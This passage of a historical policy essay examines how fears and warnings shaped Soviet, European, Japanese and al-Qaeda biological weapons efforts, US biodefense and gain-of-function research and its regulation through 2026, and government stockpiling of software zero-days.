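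Ellsberg published this account more than half a century later, after a long career as a critic of nuclear weapons, and the error about June 1961 shows that his details need checking. He also remembers the agencies predicting that the Soviets would "almost certainly" have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961. The August 1958 estimate described a force of that size only as something the Soviets could achieve. His memory may have hardened the estimate into a prediction, or RAND may have read it that way at the time, in which case its analysts were no longer taking the footnote into account.

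### Too late on firsts, too high on numbers

In these cases, American agencies tended to underestimate how soon the Soviet Union would first achieve something difficult, and to overestimate how many weapons it would then build. The 1949 atomic test came years earlier than they had predicted, and the 1953 thermonuclear test also surprised them. Their forecasts for bombers and missiles were several times too high. A first test depends mostly on ability, but a large arsenal also depends on what leaders choose to buy, which the agencies kept inferring from what the Soviet Union was able to build. The Allies had made a similar mistake about Germany.

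The first Soviet ICBM is a partial exception. Before the launches of 1957, the agencies expected the first few operational missiles in 1960 or 1961. CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* records that they then moved the date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. Most of them later settled on about January 1960. Alarm over the launches had made a fairly good estimate worse. Analysts who remembered that the 1949 Soviet atomic test came four years earlier than expected also had good reason to guess early.

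Underestimates and overestimates both led to more American weapons. The United States expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, and the shock led to a hydrogen bomb programme. It also overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles, and ordered more of its own in response. Belfield mentions the underestimate of the atomic bomb only in passing, but it matters for his advice to check whether a race exists, because a policymaker who checked in 1948 would have wrongly concluded that there was plenty of time.

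Photographs settled how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had because aircraft and launch sites are large and stand in the open. They were far less useful for judging what a Soviet laboratory was growing, and are far less useful today for judging how close a Chinese company is to a better AI model.

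## Archives and captured papers on biological weapons programmes

A biological weapons programme can be hidden in buildings that look like a vaccine plant, so historians depend on witnesses and surviving papers. Those papers are relevant to four claims that a suspicion, a warning or even a ban set off such a programme. The supposed cause was suspicion of a rival in the Soviet Union, and in Britain, France and Canada before the Second World War, and public talk about the weapons in the cases of al-Qaeda and Japan.

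### The Soviet programme and an American deception

Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* describes a Soviet "bioweapons gap". President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and his government destroyed them. But Soviet leaders believed that the United States was ahead in genetics, and assumed that it would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans developing and stockpiling these weapons. At least partly in response, they broke the treaty themselves and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

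The main history is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, they drew on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, papers from the Communist Party's Central Committee, and declassified American and British documents.

The order of events complicates Belfield's account. In testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Leitenberg dated the Central Committee's approval of a massive expansion to the end of 1971. Countries did not sign the Convention until April 1972, and it came into force in 1975. Soviet leaders therefore cannot have been reacting to an American breach of the treaty. At most, they believed that Nixon's renunciation was a sham and that the Americans would not honour the Convention either. The treaty did little to reassure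 them that Washington was complying, because the two superpowers had removed on-site verification from the British draft, which also made it easier for Moscow to cheat.

In the late 1960s the US government also gave Moscow false grounds for suspicion, through a covert operation to make the Soviets think it had a clandestine biological weapons programme. One reported channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans. In *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Wellerstein writes that officials cancelled the operation in the early 1970s, when someone realised that it was a bad idea to run it during arms control talks. But he doubts that anyone could have withdrawn the false reports, since the Soviets would hardly have believed an American announcement that part of their intelligence was invented.

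It is disputed how much the deception mattered. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake". The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises their finding that it "may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief" that the Americans had never stopped. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a stronger sentence from their book, that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. The deception could therefore have deepened an existing suspicion or caused much of the expansion, at least for anthrax. A Soviet paper that cited one of the planted reports as a reason for expanding would settle the question, but the repeated "may" suggests that the two historians did not find one.

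The Soviets also had reasons to expand that had nothing to do with the deception. They had been working on these weapons for decades, and the programme's managers stood to gain from its growth. Genetic engineering was opening up new possibilities, and CISSM describes how a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, ran a secret programme to exploit them. Wellerstein, citing Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, notes that the Soviets apparently had no way to deliver these weapons to the United States. They looked into putting them on long-range missiles, but without success. If their main purpose had been to answer an American threat, one would expect them to have solved that problem early.

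Fear of American cheating was probably one of several motives, and the deception probably strengthened that fear. It is hard to conclude more while outsiders still do not know what happened in three Soviet defence ministry laboratories.

### The Paris papers

In July 1934 Henry Wickham Steed, a former editor of The Times, published an article about secret German plans for war from the air. He said he had German War Office papers describing tests in which German agents released bacteria, then thought harmless, in the centre of Paris and measured how far they spread. Steed never made the papers public. Nordmann (2008), in *The Tyranny of Experts*, a dissertation on how misperception gave rise to biological weapons programmes, reports that Steed's executrix could not find them and thought he might have destroyed them in 1939.

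Nordmann gives good reasons for doubt. A German team could hardly have spent six hours taking measurements at one of the busiest places in Paris without anyone questioning them, and they could have run the same test at home. Steed had worked in British propaganda during the First World War, as had the novelist John Buchan, who put a German anthrax plot into a thriller in 1919. Nordmann wonders whether Steed took the idea from Buchan, or whether the Germans planted the papers to frighten their neighbours, but he has no proof of either.

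Officials took the article seriously but were not convinced by it. Three British bacteriologists advised that if any country did run such tests, they would look much like the ones Steed described. This resemblance made the papers plausible, but a competent forger would have aimed for it too. In France, the Sartory brothers wrote in a book on germ warfare that they could not swear the papers were authentic but that they "do not have the right to doubt them". Groves reasoned similarly about German uranium eight years later.

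Germany used germs in the First World War to sabotage the horses and mules of countries that supplied its enemies. The evidence suggests that its biological weapons work in the Second World War was small and confused. Nordmann reports that Hitler restricted the work to defence in May 1942 and repeated the ban in March 1943. He may have repeated it because some researchers had ignored him. Walter Schreiber, a German army medical general, told the Nuremberg court that in July 1943 Hitler had put Hermann Göring in charge of preparing for bacteriological warfare. Schreiber was a Soviet prisoner when he testified, so he may have had reason to please his captors. The Allies met no German biological attack on the battlefield.

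Nordmann writes that Britain, and eventually Canada and the United States, quickly began serious offensive programmes in response to the threat they perceived. The dates only partly support this. Geissler and Moon (1999), in *Biological and Toxin Weapons*, divide the French programme into early research from 1921 to 1926, a dormant phase until 1934, and a resurgence from 1935 until France fell in 1940. So the French began more than a decade before Steed's article, when Hitler was still a minor agitator. The resurgence does fit fear of Germany. But 1935 was also the year in which Hitler openly began to rearm, which gave French officials a better reason to worry than a magazine article. (A.T. Still University puts the resurgence in 1934, the year of the article itself.)

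Canada started planning in 1938, and Geissler and Moon place most British activity during the war. The gap of four years or more makes Steed an unlikely cause, although he may have left officials readier to believe the next report. By 1938 people had reason to fear Germany without relying on doubtful papers. The British, French and Canadian governments also wanted to be able to retaliate, a motive that did not depend on any particular report. All three had accepted the 1925 ban on using these weapons on condition that it would not bind them against an enemy who broke it.

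The French programme may have encouraged the German one. Germany captured four French laboratories in 1940, and Nordmann cites writers who think this prompted the Nazi programme. He also cites the historian Erhard Geissler, who argues that the Germans were responding to what they knew of Allied and Soviet research. France had revived its own research out of fear of Germany. If these accounts are right, that research then gave Germany a reason to do the same, which would make this a small security dilemma.

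### Zawahiri's memo

In both of those cases, governments suspected a rival. The most direct evidence that a warning about a technology itself can backfire comes from a computer that Alan Cullison of The Wall Street Journal bought in Afghanistan. He paid $1,100 for two used machines to replace a smashed laptop. ArtsJournal (2004) quotes his account that a thief had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul on 12 November 2001, the night before the city fell. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one of them.

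The files included a message of 15 April 1999 from Zawahiri to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological weapons. He wrote that, dangerous as these weapons were, al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", because its enemies kept worrying aloud about how easy they were to make. The next month, he and Atif started a programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

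This is about as direct as evidence of motive can be, because one of the two men who started the programme explained in private, a few weeks beforehand, why the weapons had come to his notice. He had no obvious reason to credit his enemies for it. It is also a clear example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

Still, Zawahiri was trying to persuade a colleague, and saying that their enemies feared these weapons could have helped him do so. He probably also exaggerated al-Qaeda's ignorance. Pita and Gunaratna note that the organisation's structure, formalised in the early 1990s, already included a committee for weapons of mass destruction. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced its interest to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Zawahiri's and Tenet's explanations could both be true, since the attack also gave American officials a reason to start issuing warnings.

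Zawahiri did not say whose concerns he had noticed. Pita and Gunaratna suggest he meant William Cohen, the American defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan, but only Leitenberg reports this.

The warnings apparently directed al-Qaeda's wish to kill large numbers of people towards a particular kind of weapon, by suggesting that it was within the group's reach. They did not create that wish, as Bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty.

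Al-Qaeda was unable to produce a biological weapon. Its first scientist failed to get what he needed and complained about money, and Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree, and the American invasion ended the work in October 2001. An American commission later found that the programme had got further than the intelligence agencies had thought. Pita and Gunaratna note that Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the Tokyo sarin attack, had also failed with anthrax, despite having plenty of money.

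So the warnings hastened al-Qaeda's attempt to make a biological weapon, but did not bring it closer to having one. The harm seems to have come from the part of the warnings that was wrong, the claim that these weapons were easy to make. If officials had described the difficulty along with the danger, they would have given Zawahiri less reason to try. The exaggeration did little good by luring al-Qaeda into wasting its resources, because a few thousand dollars would not have bought the group much else.

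### Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas and germs in war. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) explains that it did not restrict acquiring or stockpiling them. According to a popular story, Ishii Shiro, a Japanese army doctor, took the ban as a sign that germ weapons must work, since diplomats would not outlaw something useless. Ishii later led Unit 731, which developed these weapons in occupied Manchuria by experimenting on prisoners. Historians widely accept a figure of 3,000 deaths at the unit's main site.

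Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, writes that "it is said" that the signing of the Geneva Protocol first convinced Ishii of the need for biological weapons, but he names no witness. Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program* presents much the same story as fact. The support for the story is weak, but if it is true, even an agreement meant to produce restraint can signal that a weapon is feasible.

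The accounts also disagree about Ishii's reasoning. In Nordmann's version, taken from the historian Jeanne Guillemin, Ishii thought the ban would help Japan because other countries could not use such weapons and would have no defence against them. On this account, he saw the ban as a reason to think his enemies were vulnerable, rather than as evidence that the weapons worked. He would have been wrong about their vulnerability, since the Protocol allowed countries to prepare and several had reserved the right to retaliate.

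Ishii had other motives that are easier to document. Harris's *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era* describes him as an ultranationalist who promoted biological warfare partly to advance his career. By 1926 he believed it was the weapon of the future. This date fits the story about the Protocol, but it fits equally well with his having got the idea from his doctoral work in microbiology. According to Harris's *Biological Experiments*, Ishii's superiors, the militarists who dominated Japan, thought they would need such weapons to control East Asia.

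The ban did not decide when Japan's programme began either. The army set up Ishii's laboratory in 1932, seven years after the Protocol. By then he had toured research institutes in Europe and America and won the support of powerful men, including a former surgeon general. Japan had also seized Manchuria, where he could experiment on people out of sight. Without the patrons and the territory, his enthusiasm would not have produced Unit 731. French research went dormant in about 1927, the opposite of what one would expect if the ban had advertised the weapons, though the timing does not prove that the ban was the reason.

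One surviving remark shows that Ishii was overconfident at first. In February 1941 he told his superior that spreading disease deliberately was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". He did not say why he had thought it would be easier. The following year, germs that his unit had spread in China killed more than 1,700 Japanese soldiers, and the general staff lost faith in the weapons.

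Private papers are valuable in these cases because public statements concealed so much. The Soviet government signed a treaty against biological weapons a few months after approving more of them. Bin Laden spoke publicly of religious duty, while his deputy admitted only in a private message that the enemy had drawn his attention to biological weapons. A secret paper can record a motive that nobody would announce, but secrecy does not make it reliable, as Steed's readers should have remembered.

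Any such record of Ishii's thinking would have to date from the 1920s. The Japanese authorities destroyed many military documents after the surrender, and the oldest official paper on Unit 731 that Tsuneishi knows of is a 1936 memo about establishing and expanding army units. Although he has studied the subject for thirty years, he can offer only hearsay on the Geneva Protocol.

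## Records of biodefense research that creates dangerous pathogens

A country that has given up biological weapons may still fear that others will use them. Biodefense is research and preparation to protect people against biological attack or epidemics, and most of it raises little concern. In *United States Biodefense, International Law, and the Problem of Intent* (2006), Enemark counts detectors, air filters, emergency crew training and disease surveillance among the clearly benign kinds. He finds "threat assessment" projects, which explore what germs could do as weapons, less credible as defence.

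Biodefense researchers can end up creating dangerous pathogens through a series of sensible steps. A vaccine protects against particular germs, so its makers need to know which germ an enemy would use. An enemy who knows about the vaccine may alter the germ to evade it. The surest way to learn whether the vaccine would still work is to test it against the altered germ, and if nobody can obtain a sample, someone has to make one. The laboratory then holds a pathogen that it made only because it feared someone else's, and its staff know how to make more.

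### Three secret projects

On 4 September 2001 The New York Times disclosed three American projects that followed this reasoning. In Project Clear Vision, which ran from 1997 to 2000, the CIA paid the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, to build and test copies of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb for scattering germs. In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency tested whether terrorists could assemble an anthrax factory from ordinary commercial equipment without anyone noticing. Its team succeeded and made about a kilogram of highly refined powder from a harmless relative of anthrax. In Project Jefferson, which began in 1997, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically modified, to find out whether the American vaccine would stop it. American officials had asked Russia for a sample but had not received one.

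The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI attributes the secret projects to a growing perception of threat and adds that their legality was in doubt. The Biological Weapons Convention allows countries to keep types and quantities of germs that they can justify for protection. It also bans any delivery device designed to use germs for hostile purposes, with no matching exception for defence. That made Clear Vision the hardest of the three projects to defend legally. The government could argue that a copy built for testing was not designed for hostile use, while critics could reply that the design came from a Soviet weapon, whatever the Americans meant to do with it. Clinton administration officials had also disagreed about this.

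The dispute is hard to settle because it depends on intent, which an inspector cannot see. American inspectors who found a copied bomblet in Iraq would hardly have accepted that it was for defence. The US government had also left the projects out of the annual declarations that treaty members exchange to reassure one another, and in July 2001 it had rejected a draft agreement on inspections. Newspaper coverage of the projects could have given some support to a Russian officer who still believed, as Soviet leaders had in the 1970s, that Washington was cheating.

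The three projects advanced weapons technology very little. The bomblet was an old Soviet design, the modified anthrax already existed in Russia, and the Bacchus powder could not have hurt anyone. Bacchus did suggest that a small team could make a germ weapon unnoticed. But its team consisted of professionals, whereas al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo failed more from lack of skill than from lack of equipment. The projects probably did more harm by weakening other countries' confidence in the treaty.

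### The anthrax letters and the money that followed

Within weeks of the disclosure, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefense institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He had killed himself a few days earlier, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

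The FBI traced the spores to a flask in Ivins's care, partly by comparing rare genetic variants. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed that work in 2011 and found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask, but concluded that the science alone could not establish the spores' origin. The Justice Department replied that it had never relied on the science alone, and cited other evidence, such as the unusual hours Ivins had spent in his laboratory before the mailings.

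If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack in American history came from within the country's own biodefence programme. Investigators also suggested that Ivins feared for the future of his vaccine programme and hoped an attack would revive it. If so, he created a danger to make people take it seriously. But this motive is an inference about a man who denied it and has since died, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about the flask.

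American spending on biodefense rose sharply after the letters. The Arms Control Association's *The 2006 Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2006) describes how the letters and the September 11 attacks "spawned new fears of bioterrorism". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, increased its annual biodefense spending from about $50 million in 2001 to roughly $1.6 billion by 2004. In 2004 Congress set aside another $5.6 billion for a ten-year programme to buy vaccines and drugs.

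The number of high-containment laboratories also grew. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the United States had five laboratories at the highest level of containment before the attacks and would have fifteen once those under construction or planned had opened. No agency could say how many laboratories operated at the next level down. The attacker may have been an insider, and the government's response greatly increased the number of people with that kind of access.

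Judged by its timing, this is a much stronger case than the Einstein–Szilard letter. The money came within months, and the officials who moved it said why. But an attack persuaded them, rather than a warning. The many warnings of the 1990s, from the defence secretary's bag of sugar to the thriller that alarmed President Clinton, had produced far smaller sums. Most of the new money went to vaccine stocks, hospitals and basic microbiology. More than 700 microbiologists complained to NIH in 2005 that biodefense was crowding out research on more common diseases. Some of the money did pay for work like Clear Vision, at a new threat assessment centre at Fort Detrick. In 2004, an official there said its tasks included growing, modifying, packaging and dispersing dangerous agents.

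### A virus that did not yet exist

The best-known dispute about a laboratory-made pathogen concerned influenza research motivated by fear of a natural pandemic rather than an attack. The bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Some virologists thought it would never spread easily among people, because it had circulated in birds for years without gaining that ability. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altering the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research.

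The researchers said the work would show that the danger was real. Health workers would learn which mutations to look for in infected birds, so that they could act before a pandemic began, and vaccine makers could test their products against something closer to a pandemic strain. The experiment was also meant as a kind of warning. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted governments to stop dismissing the threat, and altering the virus in the laboratory was the most convincing way to show that it could change.

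Critics feared that the altered virus would escape, or that someone would copy it from the published papers. In December 2011 a board that advises the American government on biosecurity asked the journals to leave out the details needed to copy the virus. The board had never made such a request before. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop the experiments for sixty days. The halt lasted a year, and the government introduced new rules the month after it ended, as Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

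The details came out long before that. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by twelve votes to six on Fouchier's. By then Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it. The government had also failed to find a workable way to give the details only to people who needed them. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in full in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in full in June.

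The objections delayed publication by some months and the research by a year. They also drew far more attention to the two ferret papers than such papers normally get. Bostrom's attention hazard applies to the critics as much as to the researchers, although no one is known to have misused the results.

### How likely is an escape?

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, estimated the risk in 2014, starting from government records of laboratories that handled dangerous agents at the second-highest level of containment. Staff there had caught four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. Models of earlier outbreaks suggested that one infected worker would have a 5 to 60 percent chance of starting widespread transmission, if the virus spread between people about as well as ordinary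 flu. Multiplying the two figures gives a chance of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent that a laboratory doing this work would start a pandemic in any one year.

To estimate the deaths, Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect between 24 and 38 percent of the world's people and kill between 1 and 60 percent of those infected. With 7 billion people, the low end is about 17 million deaths. A 0.01 percent chance of 17 million deaths averages 1,700 a year, close to their lower estimate of 2,000. Their upper estimate was 1.4 million. These figures average a great many years without a pandemic and a very few with one. By the same estimates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have between a 1 and a 10 percent chance of causing a pandemic.

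Fouchier replied in 2015 that the accident rate came from the wrong laboratories. The recorded infections did not involve viruses, and the laboratories varied widely in what they handled and how. His own staff worked in stricter containment, had vaccinations and antiviral drugs, and would go into quarantine after any exposure. Accounting for these safeguards, he calculated that his laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

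His objection to the accident rate is reasonable, because four infections is a small number to base a rate on, and a figure for all high-containment laboratories may well be too high for one of the best. The upper end of the death toll also looks too pessimistic. It combines the spread of ordinary flu with the death rate of the most severe bird flu cases, and Fouchier's airborne virus did not kill ferrets. But his own estimate of the wait is harder to believe, because it is more than twice the age of the universe and assumes that the safeguards would all have to fail independently.

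A single mistake can defeat several safeguards at once, because people who do not know that a tube contains a dangerous virus will not take the precautions meant for one. Early in 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, accidentally contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory, where staff discovered the problem because their chickens died.

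The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Better accident records would narrow the gap, but no country requires laboratories to publish all their accidents, and pandemics are too rare for anyone to check the final figure against experience. Even a reader who finds both extremes implausible is left with a range of numbers that would justify anything from banning the research to taking no action.

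### What the work has been good for

There is limited evidence of benefits to weigh against that risk. In 2014 a group of flu specialists led by Stacey Schultz-Cherry argued that such experiments had already helped the World Health Organization choose strains for its stock of candidate vaccines. H5N1 viruses from Cambodia carried some of the mutations that the ferret work had identified, which was one reason for preparing a vaccine strain against them. Other experiments alter flu viruses for a more ordinary reason, because manufacturers need strains that grow well in eggs. In a risk and benefit study for NIH, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific judged that kind of alteration important to making vaccines at all.

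In 2014, Lipsitch and the epidemiologist Alison Galvani disputed the claim about surveillance. The effect of a mutation often depends on the rest of the virus's genes, so a list drawn from one laboratory strain may miss the danger in another. Most infected birds and many infected people never have their viruses sequenced, and a virus that can spread between people may already be spreading by the time a laboratory sequences it. Lipsitch and Galvani also argued that safer experiments, such as work on parts of a virus that cannot reproduce, could supply much of the same knowledge.

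The Cambodian example shows that somebody found the results useful. But the World Health Organization might have chosen the vaccine strain without those results, since it also selects strains because they are killing people or because older vaccines no longer match them. No H5N1 pandemic has yet tested the early warning.

It is therefore well established that fear of attacks and epidemics led to funding for experiments that made pathogens more dangerous. By its own account, NIH supported the ferret studies because it was worried about a pandemic. The participants still dispute whether the experiments raised or lowered the total danger, and they disagree about both how much danger the experiments added and how much they removed.

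### Rules on enhanced pathogens, 2014 to 2026

An enhanced pathogen is a disease agent altered in a laboratory so that it spreads more easily or does more harm. Officials usually call making one "gain-of-function research". The contaminated flu sample was one of several accidents at federal laboratories that came to light in the summer of 2014. That October, the Obama administration halted funding for such research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Reason (2025), an American magazine, reports that the first Trump administration allowed the funding to restart in 2017, provided that a panel in the health department had weighed the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments. It also reports that the panel examined only a handful of projects and approved further H5N1 work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier, and that critics complained that the rules did not restrict the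 most dangerous research.

University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the COVID-19 pandemic and concern about American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan spurred the Biden administration to write stricter rules. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or from a laboratory accident. The administration's policy of May 2024 required special review for more experiments, though fewer than an earlier draft had proposed. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave it an A minus. He thought it clearer than the old guidance, but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. That July, Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, testified to the Senate that American policy was evolving as new threats appeared.

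The 2024 policy was about to take effect when President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025 that called for a tougher replacement and suspended "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH announced its first steps two days later in its *Implementation Update* (2025) and issued a second notice in June on ending or suspending projects. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Other scientists thought its wording was broad enough to stop low-risk studies. The administration then missed its own deadlines for the new policy.

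That policy came out on 20 July 2026 and replaced the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 (United States Government, 2026). Earlier rules had mostly applied to listed agents or to germs that might cause a pandemic. The new one covers any biological agent, and bans federal money for research that is likely to produce one of seven results and could do serious harm to society. The results include making a germ more harmful, helping it to spread, changing which species it infects, weakening a vaccine's protection against it, and bringing back an extinct one. Making mirror organisms, which are built from reversed versions of life's molecules, counts as the first. The harms that officials must consider include an "information hazard", a term Bostrom also uses.

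Research that only might produce such a result can still get federal funding once an independent body confirms that the ban does not cover it. Scientists who fail to report that their work has come under the ban can lose federal funding for up to five years. The ban does not apply to privately funded research, and extending it to that research would require a new law.

Read literally, the policy would probably have barred both the H5N1 experiments and Project Jefferson, which was meant to recreate an anthrax strain that might defeat a vaccine. But it permits work on medical products against biological weapons, and it offers a faster review, in 30 days instead of 90, for borderline projects that are critical to national security. Officials will have to decide when testing a vaccine is a good enough reason to make the germ, the same question the three secret projects raised in 2001.

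Scientists disagree about whether the new policy is too strict. Lipsitch, who has asked for tighter controls for more than a decade, said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that in practice it could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology (now called ASM) objected that the ban would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. He assumes that a country that doesn't study dangerous germs will be less ready for them, which is a new form of the earlier fear.

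Some evidence already suggests that the suspension reached beyond the experiments that caused the alarm. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (2026), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, reports that the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated. Some of the projects involved antibodies and did not work directly with a pathogen.

According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), those projects were to stay suspended until agencies had issued their guidance, due within 120 days, and set up the review body, due within 90. The later deadline passed on 17 November 2026. A week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks changes in research rules, still listed the flagged work as paused and told institutions to keep watching for guidance.

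## Leaks and attacks involving stockpiled software flaws

Biodefense researchers sometimes make a dangerous germ because they fear that an enemy already has it. Security agencies face a similar choice with software, except that the flaw already exists and they only have to keep it secret. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, who has therefore had zero days to fix it. An agency that finds one can report it to the maker, who fixes it for everyone, including the foreign governments the agency spies on. Or the agency can keep the flaw secret and write an exploit, a program that uses it to break into computers. Secrecy keeps the exploit useful, but it leaves everyone who uses the software exposed, including the agency's own citizens.

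Fear of hostile hackers makes it more urgent to repair software flaws at home, but it also makes it more valuable to keep secret the flaws that give access to the hackers' own computers. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, defended keeping some flaws for that access. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation (2017), he wanted to be able to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". But agencies also want flaws for ordinary spying, and would probably keep some even if they faced no attacks.

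### Breaking in for defence

*The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan's 2017 book on hacking between nations, describes how the NSA broke into Chinese computers to help defend against attacks. The agency's network defenders were struggling with a group of Chinese hackers and asked its hacking unit for help. The unit first got into machines the hackers were using as staging posts, then into five computers from which they launched their operations. It obtained the source code of their new tools and a list of future targets that included senior White House officials. Defenders could then recognise and block the tools. NSA documents also describe how its defenders stopped an intrusion aimed at four of the most senior US military leaders.

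A government that discovers such an intrusion is unlikely to see it as defensive. Buchanan compares it with stationing troops in a rival's territory to watch for an attack, which would count as an invasion regardless of their purpose. Network intrusions are closer to spying, which states tolerate up to a point, but an intruder who can copy files may also be able to destroy them. Attackers need this access too, because a state that wants to damage a network in wartime usually has to get into it beforehand. According to Lawfare's summary of the argument, states therefore break into foreign networks whenever they can, while treating intrusions into their own as threatening.

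The NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked were never meant for the public, so they are good evidence that this operation had a defensive purpose. But they don't show whether China ever found out about the operation or how it responded, and they come from an agency describing its own successes.

### Deciding which flaws to keep

The American government makes the choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from about ten departments and agencies weigh each new flaw. "Equities" are the agencies' competing interests, since some agencies protect networks while others break into them. The officials consider how widely people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how useful the flaw would be for intelligence, and how likely someone else is to find it. The NSA provides the secretariat, although it is also one of the main users of flaws.

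The public learned few details until November 2017, when the White House published the process's charter. Dark Reading (2017) describes the pressure for openness after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked secret NSA hacking tools. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) says officials should disclose a flaw unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. The agencies decide in secret what counts as overriding, so outsiders can't easily check how strongly the policy favours repair in practice.

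### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Keeping a software flaw secret does little harm if nobody else will ever find it, but if a hostile group will find it next month, secrecy leaves the public exposed in exchange for a month of spying. In 2017, two research teams tried to estimate how likely others are to find the same flaw.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined data on more than 200 exploits from a private group of researchers they call BUSBY. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016, and more than half relied on flaws that were still publicly unknown. Ablon and Bogart estimated that the flaws stayed publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years after discovery, though a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half. Outsiders found about 5.7 percent of the stockpiled flaws over one year and less than 1 percent over 90 days.

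RAND's estimate that a flaw lasts 6.9 years on average is hard to reconcile with its yearly figure of 5.7 percent. The estimate comes from a model in which a flaw faces the same risk every year, so an average life of 6.9 years means losing about 13.5 percent of the surviving flaws a year. Part of the gap may arise because the 5.7 percent figure is a median of yearly rates that varied widely. A flaw's life could also end when the researchers who found it chose to publish it.

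In the Harvard study *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined public records and other reports of serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties reported it. In practice, both reports had to come before the flaw was fixed. Of the 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7 percent) were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 21.9 percent for Android and 3.5 percent for OpenSSL. The OpenSSL rate represents only two of 57 flaws, and the records were incomplete. For example, two teams found Heartbleed, OpenSSL's most famous flaw, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one of them.

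The Harvard team had to correct an earlier version of its work, from July 2017, in which Herr and colleagues suggested that other people's rediscovery of secret American flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted two mistakes that same month in *What You See Is What You Get*. Some of the duplicate reports for Chrome had come from the same person or from Google's automatic testing system. The revised version has lower rates for both browsers and leaves out the estimate about American flaws, because nobody outside the government knows what its stockpile contains.

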